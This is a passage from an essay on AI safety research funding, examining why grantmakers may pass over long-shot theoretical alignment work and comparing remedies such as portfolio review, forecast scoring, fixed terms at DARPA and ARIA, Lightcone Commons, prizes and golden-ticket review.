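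This is fairly strong evidence that a lack of expertise had been limiting these grants. The colleague had worked with Mendel and gave specific reasons, although the comment was part of an effort to recruit more grantmakers. The comment doesn't rule out an effect of reputation, though. The colleague may have been less comfortable defending theory because they couldn't answer technical questions about it or because they worried about looking foolish, and an expert would help in either case.

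A funder could test whether non-specialist evaluators pass over long shots because they lack knowledge or because they worry about their reputation. It could give an evaluator a confidential report from a mathematician who thinks a long-shot project is excellent. If the evaluator then recommends the project, they probably lacked only the knowledge. If they privately agree with the report but still won't put their name to a recommendation, concern for reputation is a better explanation. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI safety grants.

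In another comment on Mendel's post, a critic of Coefficient who had three calls with its staff made a similar point about expertise. The critic said that Coefficient could fund the work that specialists in the hardest parts of alignment wanted, but mostly didn't because few of its grantmakers understood those problems deeply enough. The critic added that most people who could explain the problems were also asking for money, which made it hard for the grantmakers to know how much to believe.

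Coefficient's evaluators are also short of time. Mendel wrote in late 2025 that the technical team had only three grant investigators, or about $47 million each for that year. When he received his own job offer, no other candidate was left. Hazell (2026) writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that, besides reading applications, grantmakers look for people to found new organisations and design new funding programmes.

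Time pressure probably hurts small, new projects most. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 226 public grants from Coefficient in 2025 and estimates their total at $400 million, an average of about $1.8 million. Manifund, a platform that lets selected individuals make grants quickly, made 234 grants totaling about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each. An evaluator with a large budget and little time may never get to a new theory group that needs $100,000 if it takes as long to investigate as a benchmark team that needs $5 million.

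Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution, got its first funding from a small grant of this kind. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how four people used its platform in August 2023 to give $143,000 to the group, which uses ideas from mathematical statistics to study how neural networks learn. The case shows that a risky project may depend on a small funder years before a large one takes an interest. Manifund told this story while raising money and argued that a few successes could prove the value of its programme, but proving that would also require a count of the failures.

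Some people think that funders overstate the staff shortage. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* questioned why money had to sit unspent for another year and offered to immediately name five organisations to fund. A busy funder can give more to groups it already knows, but that would not help an unfamiliar agenda. It would also make the portfolio look more cautious, even if none of the evaluators were afraid to take risks.

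If time is the main constraint, extra staff should raise the share of money that goes to long shots, because overworked evaluators will have done the quick grants first. The share should stay about the same if reputation is the main constraint, since new staff will feel the same pressure as their colleagues. Mendel reported that the team had roughly tripled both its headcount and its grants within a year, with about the same spread of impact per dollar. This suggests that the staff shortage had been holding back good grants in general. The spread of impact doesn't show whether the share of long shots changed, because a safe project such as a benchmark can have the same expected impact as a long shot such as a theorem.

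Funding for mathematical work rose. Mendel's total, combined with the earlier analysis, implies that Coefficient's 2024 technical grants outside evaluations and benchmarks came to at most about $21 million, and only part of that was for theory. By May 2026, Nadeau counted $40 million a year for mathematical work. But over that period Coefficient hired staff, brought in a specialist and attracted more outside donors, and AI became much better at mathematics. Any of these changes could have caused the increase.

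### Good applicants may be scarce

Favaloro's search for missed grants probably turned up so little partly because researchers can take jobs at AI companies instead. Braun thought Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by joining a company and doing less ambitious safety research, and a capable mathematician with a family might reasonably take such an offer. Proposals for long-shot research would then be rare even if evaluators were eager to fund them.

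But evaluators can also help create good applicants, so a count of the excellent proposals they have already received can miss projects they could help develop. About a year before Mendel wrote his post, Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing. Mendel encouraged him to make bigger plans, and their conversations with Rajashree Agrawal led to a $1 million grant. Gross and Agrawal then founded Theorem, which works on mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended. They said they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

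The story also suggests that evaluators at Coefficient have some freedom to be bold. Mendel said that his manager constantly pushed him to be more ambitious and creative, and that he could make decisions based on his own view of the research. He was writing to attract applicants, so he had a reason to describe the job favorably. But a grant a hundred times larger than the request is hard to explain if the evaluator mainly wanted to avoid trouble.

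A funder could test whether good applicants are scarce by promising a large sum for long-shot research, keeping the application short, and having outside experts score the proposals without knowing who wrote them. Scarcity would be enough to explain evaluators' past choices if few of the proposals were good, but not if many were. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals had a short application and attracted newcomers, but there appears to be no published comparison of the long-shot proposals it received with those it funded.

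Resolution's hiring will partly test Favaloro's impression that there aren't many people to fund. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, and some of its funding depends on how well it hires. If it quickly finds excellent theorists, low pay and job insecurity were probably keeping people away. If it struggles to hire despite the pay, that will support Favaloro's impression.

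Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, also thinks skilled people are scarce, but blames the way the field recruits. University clubs for effective altruism bring in fairly typical science students, whereas Wentworth thinks the hardest problems need roughly the knowledge and ability of a physicist with a doctorate and some research experience. Physicists who understand these problems tend to see ways to begin, while most newcomers do not. This is one researcher's impression, and Wentworth declined to argue for the premise that most alignment research avoids the important problems.

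### How easy work can win without anyone being afraid

Wentworth's main explanation is that researchers who choose easier problems are more likely to stay in the field, so it gradually fills up with them. This could happen even if nobody cared about reputation. Suppose two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its answers are hard to check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on an easier problem and gets some small but visible results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him.

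The effect can be large even if funders treat everyone fairly. Suppose half of new researchers start on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year, 90% of those with easy problems make enough progress to continue, compared with 60% of those with hard problems. After three years, only 23% of the remaining researchers work on hard problems, and after five years 12%. This happens without anyone rejecting a promising but risky project out of fear. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on, since selection favours them whether or not they are.

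Individual researchers may add to this by avoiding hard problems. Wentworth describes someone who briefly notices the central difficulty, sees no way to start, turns to an easier problem, and then finds a reason why that problem is useful. Friends and colleagues who treat the work as valuable make this more comfortable. Researchers may therefore drop the ambitious version of a proposal before an evaluator sees it.

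Selection and reputational pressure should affect different stages of funding. If selection is the main cause, first grants should include many hard problems, which should then disappear as researchers give up or fail to win renewals. If evaluators are afraid of failure, hard problems should already be rarer among first grants than among the proposals received. Renewals are harder to interpret, because an evaluator might end a failing project for fear of blame or because the researcher has run out of ideas.

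*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) provides some of the data for this comparison. It lists the projects and mentor streams advertised by four training programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labels them by research theme. Many researchers enter the field through fellowships like these, so the list is a useful record of what newcomers are invited to work on before funders decide whom to keep in the field.

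A project's theme doesn't show how likely it is to fail, and a list of projects doesn't show how much money each received. Fellowships last only a few months, so mentors will naturally offer projects a beginner can finish in that time. A list full of incremental projects would therefore be weak evidence that funders dislike long shots, especially since even people who want more ambitious research often advise new researchers to start with something narrow.

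Grant records would cover the later stages. *Announcing Trace* introduced a Manifund database of more than 4,500 grants, worth $2.8 billion, to over 1,800 recipients since 2003. Users can search by funder or recipient and break the money down by cause area. To compare long shots with incremental research, someone would still have to read and classify the grant descriptions, preferably without knowing how the projects had turned out. They could then check whether long shots were already rare among first grants or mostly lost funding at renewal. They would also need the rejected applications, which funders generally keep private.

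## Judging evaluators on portfolios, forecasts and reasoning

A funder that keeps good records can judge an evaluator on many grants together instead of reacting to each failure. This matters most for long shots. In the earlier example, they succeeded 8% of the time for good evaluators and 2% for poor ones, so a single failure was very weak evidence that an evaluator was poor.

### Twenty grants instead of one

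Suppose an evaluator makes 20 long-shot grants with independent results, and each grant has an 8% chance of success if the evaluator is good and a 2% chance if the evaluator is poor. The chance of at least one success is then 81% for a good evaluator (1 − 0.92²⁰) and 33% for a poor one (1 − 0.98²⁰). Observers who start with a probability of 0.5 that the evaluator is good should lower it to 0.22 if all 20 grants fail. If exactly one succeeds, they should raise it only to 0.55, because poor evaluators get exactly one success nearly as often as good ones do. If two or more succeed, they should raise it to 0.89.

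| Long-shot grants | Chance of a success, good evaluator | Chance of a success, poor evaluator | Belief if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 0.48 |
| 5, independent | 34% | 10% | 0.42 |
| 20, independent | 81% | 33% | 0.22 |
| 20, sharing one doubtful assumption | 48% | 28% | 0.42 |

A good evaluator who makes five long-shot grants has a 66% chance of no successes. A funder that replaced every evaluator with no successes after five such grants would therefore lose about two-thirds of its good ones.

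Correlated failures make a long record much less informative. Suppose all 20 grants depend on the same assumption about neural networks, which has a 50% chance of being wrong, and all 20 fail if it is wrong. To keep each grant's overall odds the same, a good evaluator's grants must succeed 16% of the time when the assumption holds, and a poor one's 4%. The good evaluator's chance of at least one success is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.84²⁰), or 48%. Twenty failures lower observers' belief that the evaluator is good only to 0.42, the same as five independent failures would. If observers later learn that the assumption was wrong, they should ignore the failures, unless a good evaluator would have spotted the flaw.

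Judging an evaluator on a whole portfolio helps because the donor waits longer before deciding whether to keep them. The results reveal the same information either way, since Bayes' rule gives the same final belief whether observers update after every grant or wait for all 20. In the earlier example with a bar of 0.5, an evaluator kept the donor's trust 5% of the time after a single long shot and 80% of the time after a single safe grant. If the donor waits for 20 results, an evaluator who made only long shots has a 57% chance of passing. One who made only safe grants needs at least 17 successes and has a 49% chance. This removes the bias toward safe grants, but a review after five grants would still favour them, with a 38% chance of passing compared with 22% for long shots.

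But an evaluator who makes four long-shot grants a year needs five years to reach 20, and if each takes eight years to produce a result, the last result will arrive nearly 13 years after the first grant. In the example, a poor evaluator's long shots do 2.4 units less good on average than a good one's, so a donor who keeps a poor evaluator while waiting loses that much per grant. Combining a whole team's grants would give an answer sooner, but strong colleagues' results could then mask a weak evaluator's.

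Funders also have trouble finding out what happened to their grants. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a small grants programme, and its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes an attempt to collect three-year reports from the first group of grantees and one-year reports from the second. Many hadn't replied, some because the request went to their spam folders. If grantees whose projects failed are less likely to reply, the portfolio will look better than it was, but counting every missing reply as a failure would make it look worse than it was.

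Large funders may describe their records mainly through their successes. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger says he struggled for years to explain the organisation's record clearly, and then lists its biggest wins. One began in 2019 with $250,000 for a student side project that became the MATS training programme. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Hits-based giving is meant to produce successes like this, but the letter doesn't say how many early bets failed, so readers can't work out a success rate.

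### Probabilities recorded in advance

A funder can check an evaluator's forecasts as well as whether the grants succeeded or failed. Before making a grant, the evaluator writes down the probability of a specific result by a specific date. For a mathematical agenda, the question might be whether three named experts will agree by the end of 2030 that the team has proved a guarantee covering some real neural networks. Naming the judges and the date in advance makes it harder to redefine success later.

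The Brier score, which meteorologists developed to grade weather forecasts, is the average squared gap between forecasts and results:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose an evaluator gives one benchmark a 90% chance of success and another 80%, and gives two theoretical agendas 10% and 5%. The first benchmark succeeds and everything else fails. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.64, 0.01 and 0.0025, which average about 0.17. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the second benchmark, which the evaluator wrongly expected to succeed, and the failed agendas add very little. Scoring forecasts this way penalizes evaluators for overconfidence rather than for failed projects. It also keeps a donor from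 later mistaking a long shot for a safe grant that went wrong.

An evaluator might try to escape blame by calling every long shot hopeless. The Brier score discourages this, but only slightly. If the true chance of success is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

which is lowest when the forecast is honest. For a true chance of 8%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.0736. A forecast of 2% has an expected score of 0.0772, and a forecast of zero gets 0.08. These differences are tiny compared with the effect of luck, since one success adds about 0.85 to the honest forecaster's squared error for that grant. A better safeguard is that an evaluator who forecasts a 2% chance will have more trouble getting the grant approved.

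It can take decades to test whether someone forecasts rare successes accurately. Suppose an evaluator gives every long shot a 10% chance, but only 5% succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with no more than a 5% risk of wrongly faulting an accurate forecaster, a funder would need about 180 results. A weather forecaster gets that many in six months, but an evaluator who makes four long-shot grants a year would need 45 years.

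Funders should also avoid ranking evaluators by their raw scores, where lower is better. Someone with perfectly accurate forecasts can expect 0.16 on grants with an 80% chance of success and 0.0475 on grants with a 5% chance. The best scores would therefore go to people who fund projects that are almost certain to fail, including worthless ones. A fairer method would be to have several people forecast the same grants and compare their scores. Even then, the scores would measure only how well evaluators estimate the odds, and a good evaluator also has to find projects whose success would matter.

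An evaluator could make short-term forecasts, such as the chance that a team will hire two theorists within a year or prove a result for a simplified algorithm within two. Scores on dozens of these forecasts might show fairly quickly whether the evaluator understands the team and its problem. But if the evaluator's standing depended on these scores, projects with clear milestones would become more attractive, and incremental research has more such milestones.

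### Reviewing the reasons for a grant

A funder can avoid the long wait for results by judging the decision instead. A reviewer reads the file as it stood on the day of the grant, preferably without knowing how the project turned out, and checks whether the evaluator spoke to the right people, looked for evidence against the project, gave sensible odds and compared the project with other uses of the money. An evaluator who did all this would get credit for a good decision even if the research failed.

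Reviewers see mostly what the evaluator could put in writing, so they are no better placed than the original approver to judge a theoretical agenda. Evaluators who expect such reviews will favour projects they can write up convincingly, and may spend time writing that they could have spent talking to researchers.

Reviewers can partly correct for this by repeating some of the investigation. They could interview the team themselves, or ask a mathematician whether the evaluator understood the central difficulty. Doing this for every grant would take too much staff time, but a funder could do it for a few chosen at random, so that evaluators couldn't prepare only their easiest cases.

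Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's questioning of its programme officers as a kind of spot check. He and Tuna wanted officers who would make the decisions the two of them would make if they had more expertise, context and time, and they asked about details mainly to see how far they could trust each officer. Such checks work less well when an officer reaches a conclusion they dislike, because they can't easily tell whether the officer knows something they don't or has made a mistake.

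### The 50/40/10 rule

In 2017, Open Philanthropy was still testing a system that divided each programme officer's portfolio into three parts. Leaders wanted to understand at least half of the portfolio fairly well and be very excited about that half. For another 40%, they had to be able to see why the grants might look exciting to someone with more context, even if they weren't convinced themselves. They would defer entirely to the officer on the remaining 10%, even if they saw no case for a grant, as long as the downside risks were manageable.

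The last tenth removes the need to persuade, so it should help projects that are hard to explain. Mathematical research should usually meet the condition about downside risks, but a controversial political project might not. The rule also somewhat weakens the penalty for failure, since leaders who agreed in advance to fund things they didn't understand have less reason to be shocked when one fails. But Karnofsky doesn't describe any promise that failures in this part won't count against the officer, or any extra reward for successes.

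The tenth may also be too small to judge anyone by. A new grantmaker at Coefficient who moved $30 million in a year would have $3 million for long shots, enough for three grants of $1 million each. A good evaluator would have a 22% chance of at least one success, and would need almost seven years to make 20 such grants. The $160 million grant to Resolution would fit within the tenth only if the portfolio were at least $1.6 billion, which is more than Coefficient expected to spend on AI safety in all of 2026.

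The 50% requirement also rewards officers for pleasing their leaders, which matters less if those leaders like unusual research. In the 2026 letter, Berger wrote that as Coefficient Giving grows and works with more donors, it will face a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" toward caution. His proposed remedies include giving staff more autonomy and shortening the approval process for lower-risk grants, though faster approval may make safe grants more attractive to busy evaluators.

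Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published any results from the rule, such as how the three parts of the portfolio compared. If the grants that leaders couldn't understand turned out as well as those they loved, the leaders' approval added little, and the 10% should probably have been larger.

### Fixed terms at DARPA and ARIA

Some research agencies try to encourage boldness by limiting how long an evaluator can stay. The best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology for the US military. Its programme managers plan and run their own research programmes. They typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. In a DARPA report, one office director put annual turnover at about 25%.

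Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) borrowed the idea. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* says programme directors usually get three years, with a possible extension of two. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who previously worked at DARPA, calls a fixed term "an invitation to be bold". Each director controls about £25 million on average, since ARIA's *A new chapter* (2025) counted 16 directors and more than £400 million in commitments.

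A fixed term weakens the threat of dismissal, because a director who has to leave anyway loses little if a programme fails in the final year. A three-year appointment also gives more security than an invitation to recommend grants for a single round. ARIA's *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible* also tells the public that many of the agency's efforts will miss their targets and that the successes will bring massive returns. In *ARIA has appointed its programme directors*, Coe says that ARIA explicitly rejects short-term accountability and that a legal framework protects this approach for a decade.

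But departing directors need another job, and their next employer will look at what they achieved. In Holmstrom's model, reputation matters most to people with much of their career ahead of them, and a fixed term only changes who will judge them. Directors who want an extension will be judged sooner. If ARIA decides on extensions near the end of the third year, these directors have a reason to choose projects that will look good by then, just as young venture firms had a reason to take companies public early.

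In DARPA's own report, Stefanie Tompkins, who was running one of the agency's offices, said that people become more averse to risk the longer they stay, because they start refining their existing work instead of throwing it out and starting again. This explanation has little to do with fear of dismissal. If she is right, fixed terms help by bringing in people with new ideas, and would do so even if nobody cared about reputation.

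Short terms suit some long shots better than others. DARPA's *Our Research* says that programmes last three to five years on average, after which the agency moves its resources elsewhere and the managers typically leave. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, a book about the agency, explains that DARPA can still pursue long-term goals through "multigenerational" programmes, in which promising early results lead to further work. This suits a technology that improves in stages, but a mathematical agenda might produce nothing promising for six years and then succeed, after the manager who believed in it had left.

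Frequent departures also make it harder to judge evaluators on their portfolios, because the results of slow research arrive after the evaluators have left. The agencies could still follow up on former managers' programmes and credit the managers years later, which would at least give their next employers useful information.

The evidence that fixed terms cause boldness comes mostly from people who run these agencies and have seen the system closely. But DARPA also gives its managers large budgets and unusual freedom, and it recruits people who like risk, which could also explain the boldness. ARIA is too young to have a record of long-term results. It opened applications for its third group of directors in 2026. In *Become an ARIA Programme Director*, Fisher asked for people with the imagination and judgement to spot transformational bets, even if they had no finished plan.

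### Lightcone Commons and the market for evaluators

In 2026 Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure launched a platform on which evaluators compete for donors' trust. According to his announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, funders rank the evaluators they trust and decide how much to allocate through each. They can also fund projects directly. Each evaluator receives 2% of the money allocated through them, and the platform takes another 3%, with lower rates for very large donors.

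An evaluator who directs $1 million therefore earns $20,000 whether the money goes to a benchmark or a theorem, with no immediate penalty if a long shot fails and no bonus if it succeeds. Evaluators can earn more by persuading funders to allocate more money next time. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. If evaluators directed $20 million of that, their fees would total $400,000. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* admits that the pay won't quite match industry salaries.

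The platform plans a new round every three months, much too often for funders to judge evaluators by the success of long-shot research, so they have to rely on other signs. Habryka advises funders who don't already trust an evaluator to spend about ten hours reading evaluations and following recorded debates between evaluators. This form of reasoning review may reveal more than a polished write-up because critics can ask awkward questions, but it also rewards people who argue well and already have a following. Of the arrangements described here, it creates the clearest popularity incentive.

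However, an evaluator may need to be popular with only a few funders, because no funder or evaluator can block someone else's grant. Suppose ten funders each have $2 million, and nine consider an evaluator reckless while the tenth gives the evaluator half their budget. The evaluator directs $1 million, whereas a committee that needed a majority would have given them nothing. Evaluators with unusual views can therefore focus on donors who share those views, if such donors exist.

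Zvi Mowshowitz, who was an evaluator in the first round and so stood to earn the fee, welcomed the platform in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). He expected new donors would otherwise give a lot of money to "legible, safe choices" and to bureaucratic organisations that make correlated mistakes. He also liked being able to skip areas he didn't know well. He worried most that the job could damage his and other evaluators' judgement. He had seen no sign of this in his work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but he planned to watch for it.

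Lightcone Commons also lets funders appoint direct grantors, who can make grants immediately from their own budgets. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from that round goes back into the grantor's budget. The platform encourages funders to add to the budgets of grantors whose choices evaluators later rate very highly, and to repay grantors part of what they gave to projects that narrowly miss being funded.

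This rewards someone who discovers a good project early, but the reward depends on other evaluators' opinions. Suppose a grantor has $100,000 and makes five grants of $20,000. If later evaluators would support each ordinary project with a probability of 80% and each strange one with a probability of 20%, the grantor can expect to recover $80,000 by funding five ordinary projects and $20,000 by funding five strange ones. Grantors who want to keep their discretion will try to predict what their colleagues will like. Funders could reduce this problem by topping up a grantor's budget whatever the next round decides, at least until the projects have had time to produce some results.

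The lack of vetoes makes it easier to fund harmful projects as well as unusual ones. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worried that AI safety might be returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, when a fund backed by FTX's founder let selected people give away its money. Young asked which grants had been most harmful and what Lightcone Commons could do better. He wanted a system for reporting people, one that took wider effects into account, but didn't know how to build it without discouraging people from acting. It is hard to remove the penalty for research that merely fails while keeping one for grants that foreseeably hurt others.

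Lightcone Commons has decided its first round of grants, but the research has had no time to succeed or fail. A useful early sign would be whether evaluators who recommend obscure projects attract more or less money in later rounds.

### Paying for success afterwards

A prize pays for work after it has succeeded, so the funder doesn't have to predict who will succeed. Prizes alone mainly change researchers' incentives. Impact certificates extend the idea to the people who choose projects. An early backer pays for the research in return for a share in it, and if the work succeeds, a later funder buys that share. The backer then profits from good judgement, much as a venture capitalist does.

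Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of success. A backer who owns the whole certificate breaks even on average only if success pays $2 million. At that payment, a good evaluator whose choices succeed 8% of the time can expect $160,000 back on each investment, while a poor one whose choices succeed 2% of the time can expect $40,000 and gradually runs out of money. This increases the reward for success but keeps a penalty for failure, since backers whose projects fail lose some of their savings instead of their reputation. Evaluators without savings could still take part if a funder gave them a small share of each certificate.

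Existing prizes in alignment are far smaller. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on making AI systems that accept correction from people. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) describes awarding $27,000 from the fund in July and another $48,000 in September to about two dozen researchers. The largest prize he describes in detail was $14,000, for Rubi Hudson. A researcher with a 5% chance of winning that amount could justify spending only $700 on the project in advance. Harms hopes that later prizes will be large and predictable enough for researchers to aim for them.

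These prizes also went to work that fell short of the rare breakthrough that would justify a long shot. Harms didn't consider any of the past year's publications a huge leap, and he passed over several of the field's most important thinkers because he wanted to support active researchers who weren't yet established. Those are sensible ways to spend a small fund. But Harms alone chose the winners, so anyone hoping for future prizes has a reason to work on what he finds valuable. A panel would spread that influence across more people, though its members might favour work they could all agree on.

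Larger prizes would have other problems. Backers of slow research would have to trust that a funder will still exist, and still want to pay, ten years later. If nobody can agree whether a theorem made AI safer, the value of its certificate will depend on the buyer's opinion. Certificates can also encourage dangerous projects, because a backer profits from a great success but normally pays nothing for harm to other people. A buyer could refuse to reward any project that was reckless from the start, even if it turned out well, but this would deter backers only if they believed the buyer would do it.

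Staged contests offer money sooner by rewarding early progress. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises one such contest, the Laude Institute's Moonshots programme, which receives $17.25 million from the US National Science Foundation and further money from the technology industry. A committee gives eight teams $250,000 each, and after six months the teams compete for $10 million in longer-term funding. Bak-Coleman compares this to a start-up accelerator and thinks the choice of topics favours industry. The small first stage makes failure cheaper, since the committee can try eight ideas for $2 million. But a team working on a hard theorem would probably have little to present after six months, and could easily lose to one that had built a working demonstration.

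## Letting one supporter, a programme director or a lottery decide

Even when a donor judges an evaluator fairly, a risky proposal can go unfunded because too few of the evaluator's colleagues like it. Some funders therefore let one enthusiastic reviewer or official decide, and others draw lots among proposals that are good enough. These rules change which projects get funded and who gets the blame when one fails.

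### How averaging buries an enthusiast

Suppose three reviewers score three proposals out of 10, and the funder can afford only one.

| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average | Gap between top two scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mathematical agenda | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6.0 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Training course | 8 | 8 | 1 | 5.7 | 0 | 3.3 |

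A funder that ranks proposals by average score will choose the benchmark. The mathematical agenda wins only if the funder looks at the highest score, or at how far that score is above the others. A funder that looked only for disagreement would choose the training course, which two reviewers liked and one hated.

If one supporter is enough to fund a proposal, a funder will back more good proposals but also many more bad ones. Suppose a funder receives 100 unusual proposals, of which 10 are excellent and 90 are worthless. Each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of supporting an excellent proposal and a 10% chance of supporting a worthless one. If a proposal needs two supporters, the funder will back 2.2 excellent proposals and 2.5 worthless ones on average. If it needs only one, the funder will back 6.6 excellent proposals and 24.4 worthless ones. The looser rule therefore adds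 4.4 excellent proposals but takes 26 more grants, so it is better only if an excellent proposal does at least six times as much good as the next best use of the money. Long-shot research might easily meet that condition, but benchmarks probably wouldn't.

### Golden tickets in Denmark and the United States

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Feliciani, in *Wildcard in the review panel*, describes it as a way to help risky or niche projects that a reviewer fears others will overlook. The private Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used one since 2017 in a programme for unconventional research. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment* (2025), the grants last up to two years and are worth up to 2 million kroner (about $300,000), and the programme uses a golden ticket because panels that work by consensus may exclude ideas that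 look "unripe, too risky and even naive at first glance".

Three members of an international panel rate each application separately, without knowing who wrote it. One criterion on Villum Fonden's 2022 review form is whether the idea is unlikely to suit an ordinary research programme, so an obviously fundable project can lose marks. Each reviewer may cast one "decisive vote" and must explain it in writing. The vote doesn't quite guarantee funding. Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025) says the foundation "strives" to fund every application that receives one, but an applicant can still fail a final CV check.

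If a project funded through a decisive vote fails, the foundation can trace the decision to one reviewer. Under ordinary scoring, three reviewers would have shared the responsibility. But because reviewers work separately, a reviewer casting the decisive vote doesn't know whether colleagues disliked the proposal. That removes the open disagreement that made Ben copy Ann in Scharfstein and Stein's model. A panel that let reviewers cast decisive votes after a discussion would lose this advantage. Villum also warns the public to expect failures. In a 2019 announcement from the Niels Bohr Institute, the foundation's head of science, Bjørnholm, said some projects were "bound not to lead anywhere".

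When applications are anonymous, a reviewer can't defend a failed choice by pointing to the applicant's reputation. Because the vote is optional, a nervous reviewer can leave it unused. The share of reviewers who never cast their vote would be an easy but rough measure of how exposed to blame they feel.

Reviewers would often have a proposal to use a ticket on. Wang examined votes from one Swiss National Science Foundation call and found that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

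The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is also trying golden tickets. Its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes trials in a single sentence, "to make bolder bets on novel ideas". In July the White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026) recommended golden tickets to science agencies generally. The American Institute of Physics noted that the report described a pilot already running in NSF's technology directorate. NSF has since set up an Office of Metascience, which it says will expand the initiatives that work and end those that don't. But the pilot, a partnership with the think tank Institute for Progress, is private and its results may never become public, according to rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding*.

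Secrecy would be a pity, because nobody has shown whether golden tickets lead to better research. Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* describes a study of Villum's programme that Villum itself paid for. The published research on the programme that Wang cites uses interviews and surveys about how grantees perceive risk. It doesn't compare the grantees' results with those of projects chosen another way.

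### Wang's test on rejected papers

Evidence on rejected proposals is scarce, so in September 2026 Wang instead studied papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores, including those for many papers it rejects. Authors can publish rejected papers elsewhere, so Wang could count their later citations. The data cover 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024, but the main analysis leaves out 2020 because the conference used an unusual scoring scale that year.

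Wang compared rules for choosing which rejected papers should get hypothetical extra places at the conference. The largest budget, equal to 10% of the papers accepted each year, gave 686 extra places. Wang ranked each paper by its two-year citations, as a percentile among papers submitted in the same year, and compared each rule with a lottery among all the rejected papers.

| How to choose the extra papers | Average citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
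|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Wang identified lone supporters by measuring the gap between a paper's two highest scores and adjusting it for the average score and the number of reviewers. Choosing papers by average score outperformed choosing them for lone support by 7.75 percentile points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). This advantage was larger in every other period and citation window Wang examined, reaching about 12 points.

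At the 10% budget, Wang found lone support practically equivalent to a lottery, meaning that the difference was almost certainly less than five points either way. At 5%, lone support came out 2.5 points below the lottery, and the result was too uncertain to call the two equivalent. Wang chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, which slightly weakens the claim of equivalence but doesn't affect the 7.75-point gap.

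That gap partly reflects how Wang defined lone support. The adjustment removes what the average score predicts, so the rule would often pick a paper that one reviewer loved and everyone else thought was terrible. A reviewer with a real golden ticket would probably give some weight to the paper's other merits. Choosing by the highest single score, without that adjustment, did nearly as well as choosing by the average.

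But the highest score seems to have worked mainly because papers with one excellent score tend to have good averages. Once Wang adjusted for the average, the highest score did no better than a lottery. The most direct evidence that a supporter's score added little to the average comes from pairs of papers that Wang matched on year, number of reviewers and average score. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated acceptance line. Across the 698 pairs with known citations, the papers with such a supporter ranked only 0.17 points higher, with an interval of −2.6 to 2.8.

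None of these reviewers had a ticket to use. Someone who can rescue only one paper may think harder about which one to choose, and may know things that a score can't express. Wang also found citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers. The ranking of the rules held up under several assumptions about the rest, but those missing papers could include some that a lone supporter was right about.

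### Average citations and rare successes

Golden tickets are meant to find a few extraordinary projects, and an average percentile is a poor way to detect them. Suppose one selection rule yields 100 papers at the 60th percentile, while another yields 95 at the 50th and 5 at the 99.9th. The first set has an average percentile of 60 and the second 52.5, a gap close to the one Wang found. Suppose also that a paper at the 60th percentile is worth 1 unit of good, one at the 50th is worth 0.8, and one at the 99.9th is worth 40. The first set is then worth 100 units and the second 276. The average percentile doesn't reflect this difference because a paper can score at most 100, however valuable it is.

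Counting major successes directly would be fairer but would need more data. If 1% of the papers chosen by average score became major successes, compared with 2% of those chosen by lone support, filling 686 places each way would give about 7 and 14 successes. A difference that size would be statistically significant by the usual standard only about a third of the time, even with complete citation records. Wang's data are public, so someone could at least check how many papers from each set reached the top 1%.

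Citations may also favour average scores because both reward broad appeal. A paper earns citations when many researchers find it useful, and its average score reflects how many reviewers liked it. But a theorem might make AI systems much safer even if only three people at one company used it. Two years is also a short time, since highly novel papers are often cited little at first.

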